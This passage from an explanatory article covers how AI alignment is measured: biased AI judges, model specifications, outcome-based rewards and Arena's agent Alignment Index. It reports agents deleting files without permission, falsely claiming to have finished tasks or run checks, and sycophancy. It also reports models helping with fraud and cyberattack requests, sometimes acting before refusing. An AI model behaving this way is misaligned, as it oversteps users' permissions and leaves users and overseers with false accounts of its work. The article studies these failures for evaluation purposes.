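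Language models usually score the answers when a rubric is applied to thousands of them, and they have their own biases. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. Specific rubric items leave less room for this bias than a question about overall quality, but a vague item such as "shows good judgement" leaves nearly as much.

A specification is broader than a rubric and describes how a model should behave in general. OpenAI's specification in April 2025, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so the rule didn't stop the update.

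Specifications also have to say which principle takes priority when two conflict. When Anthropic trained an earlier Claude model on a list of principles, it drew one at random each time the model revised or compared answers. The model saw every principle many times, but this method did not set priorities among them. Buyl and colleagues point out that narrower principles conflict less often but cover fewer cases, so annotators have discretion either way.

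### Waiting for the outcome

A developer can avoid some of these arguments by basing rewards on what happens to the user afterwards, so that flattery is rewarded only if it helps. A month after the system gives advice about a quarrel, the developer could ask whether the two people are on speaking terms. After tutoring, it could look at exam results.

Such checks take a lot of data because an answer usually has only a small influence on the outcome. If 50% of users make peace after talking to one version of a model and 55% after talking to another, a developer would need outcomes for about 1,560 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one user in five answers the follow-up question, the developer would need about 7,800 users per version. People whose quarrel ended badly may also be less likely to answer. The developer must also assign users to the versions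 at random, or differences between the users could explain the result.

Somebody still has to choose which outcome to measure. Reconciliation is usually a good sign after a quarrel between friends, but it could be a terrible sign if the user was trying to leave a violent partner. Exam results are easier to defend as a measure, although a tutor rewarded for them may neglect anything that isn't on the exam.

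### Measuring what agents do

Agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of only writing replies, leave a record that researchers can check. Arena introduced its Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, comparing 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. Arena counts three kinds of failure:

- Unauthorised action means going beyond what the user asked for or allowed, such as deleting files without permission.
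- False attribution means attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
- Deceptive completion means claiming to have finished a task that isn't finished.

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best models, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes falsely claimed to have run checks. A user who believed such a claim might well have voted for the model.

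Arena's older ranking of agents is more exposed to this problem. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and averages four signals: whether users confirm that the task is done, whether they praise or complain, whether they accept the model's corrections, and how well the model recovers from its own faulty commands. The first three depend on what users say, so an agent that is good at appearing to have finished the task could score well on them.

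The Alignment Index covers only part of what people mean by alignment. Its sessions involve practical work, such as writing code (17.5% of the 160,480 agent tasks Arena recorded in one week) and looking things up (10.8%). None of the three failures covers flattery or bad advice. They also exclude harm to other people that the user has asked for, because an agent that carries out a fraud at the user's request has not exceeded its instructions.

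A separate Arena ranking, published on 3 December 2026, tests that case. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, Arena selected 735 dangerous requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Fifteen open-weight models received each request five times in a sandbox with no internet access, and other models judged whether they had helped. The tested models helped in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They helped more often with fraud (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%).

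In 29.5% of cases, a model eventually refused but had already taken some action. An annotator comparing only the final replies would see a proper refusal. This is the strongest argument for measuring behaviour directly, although a sandbox can't show how a model would respond to a real person who kept pressing it. Arena also had to decide which 735 requests a model should refuse, and a security researcher testing their own network might disagree with some of its choices.
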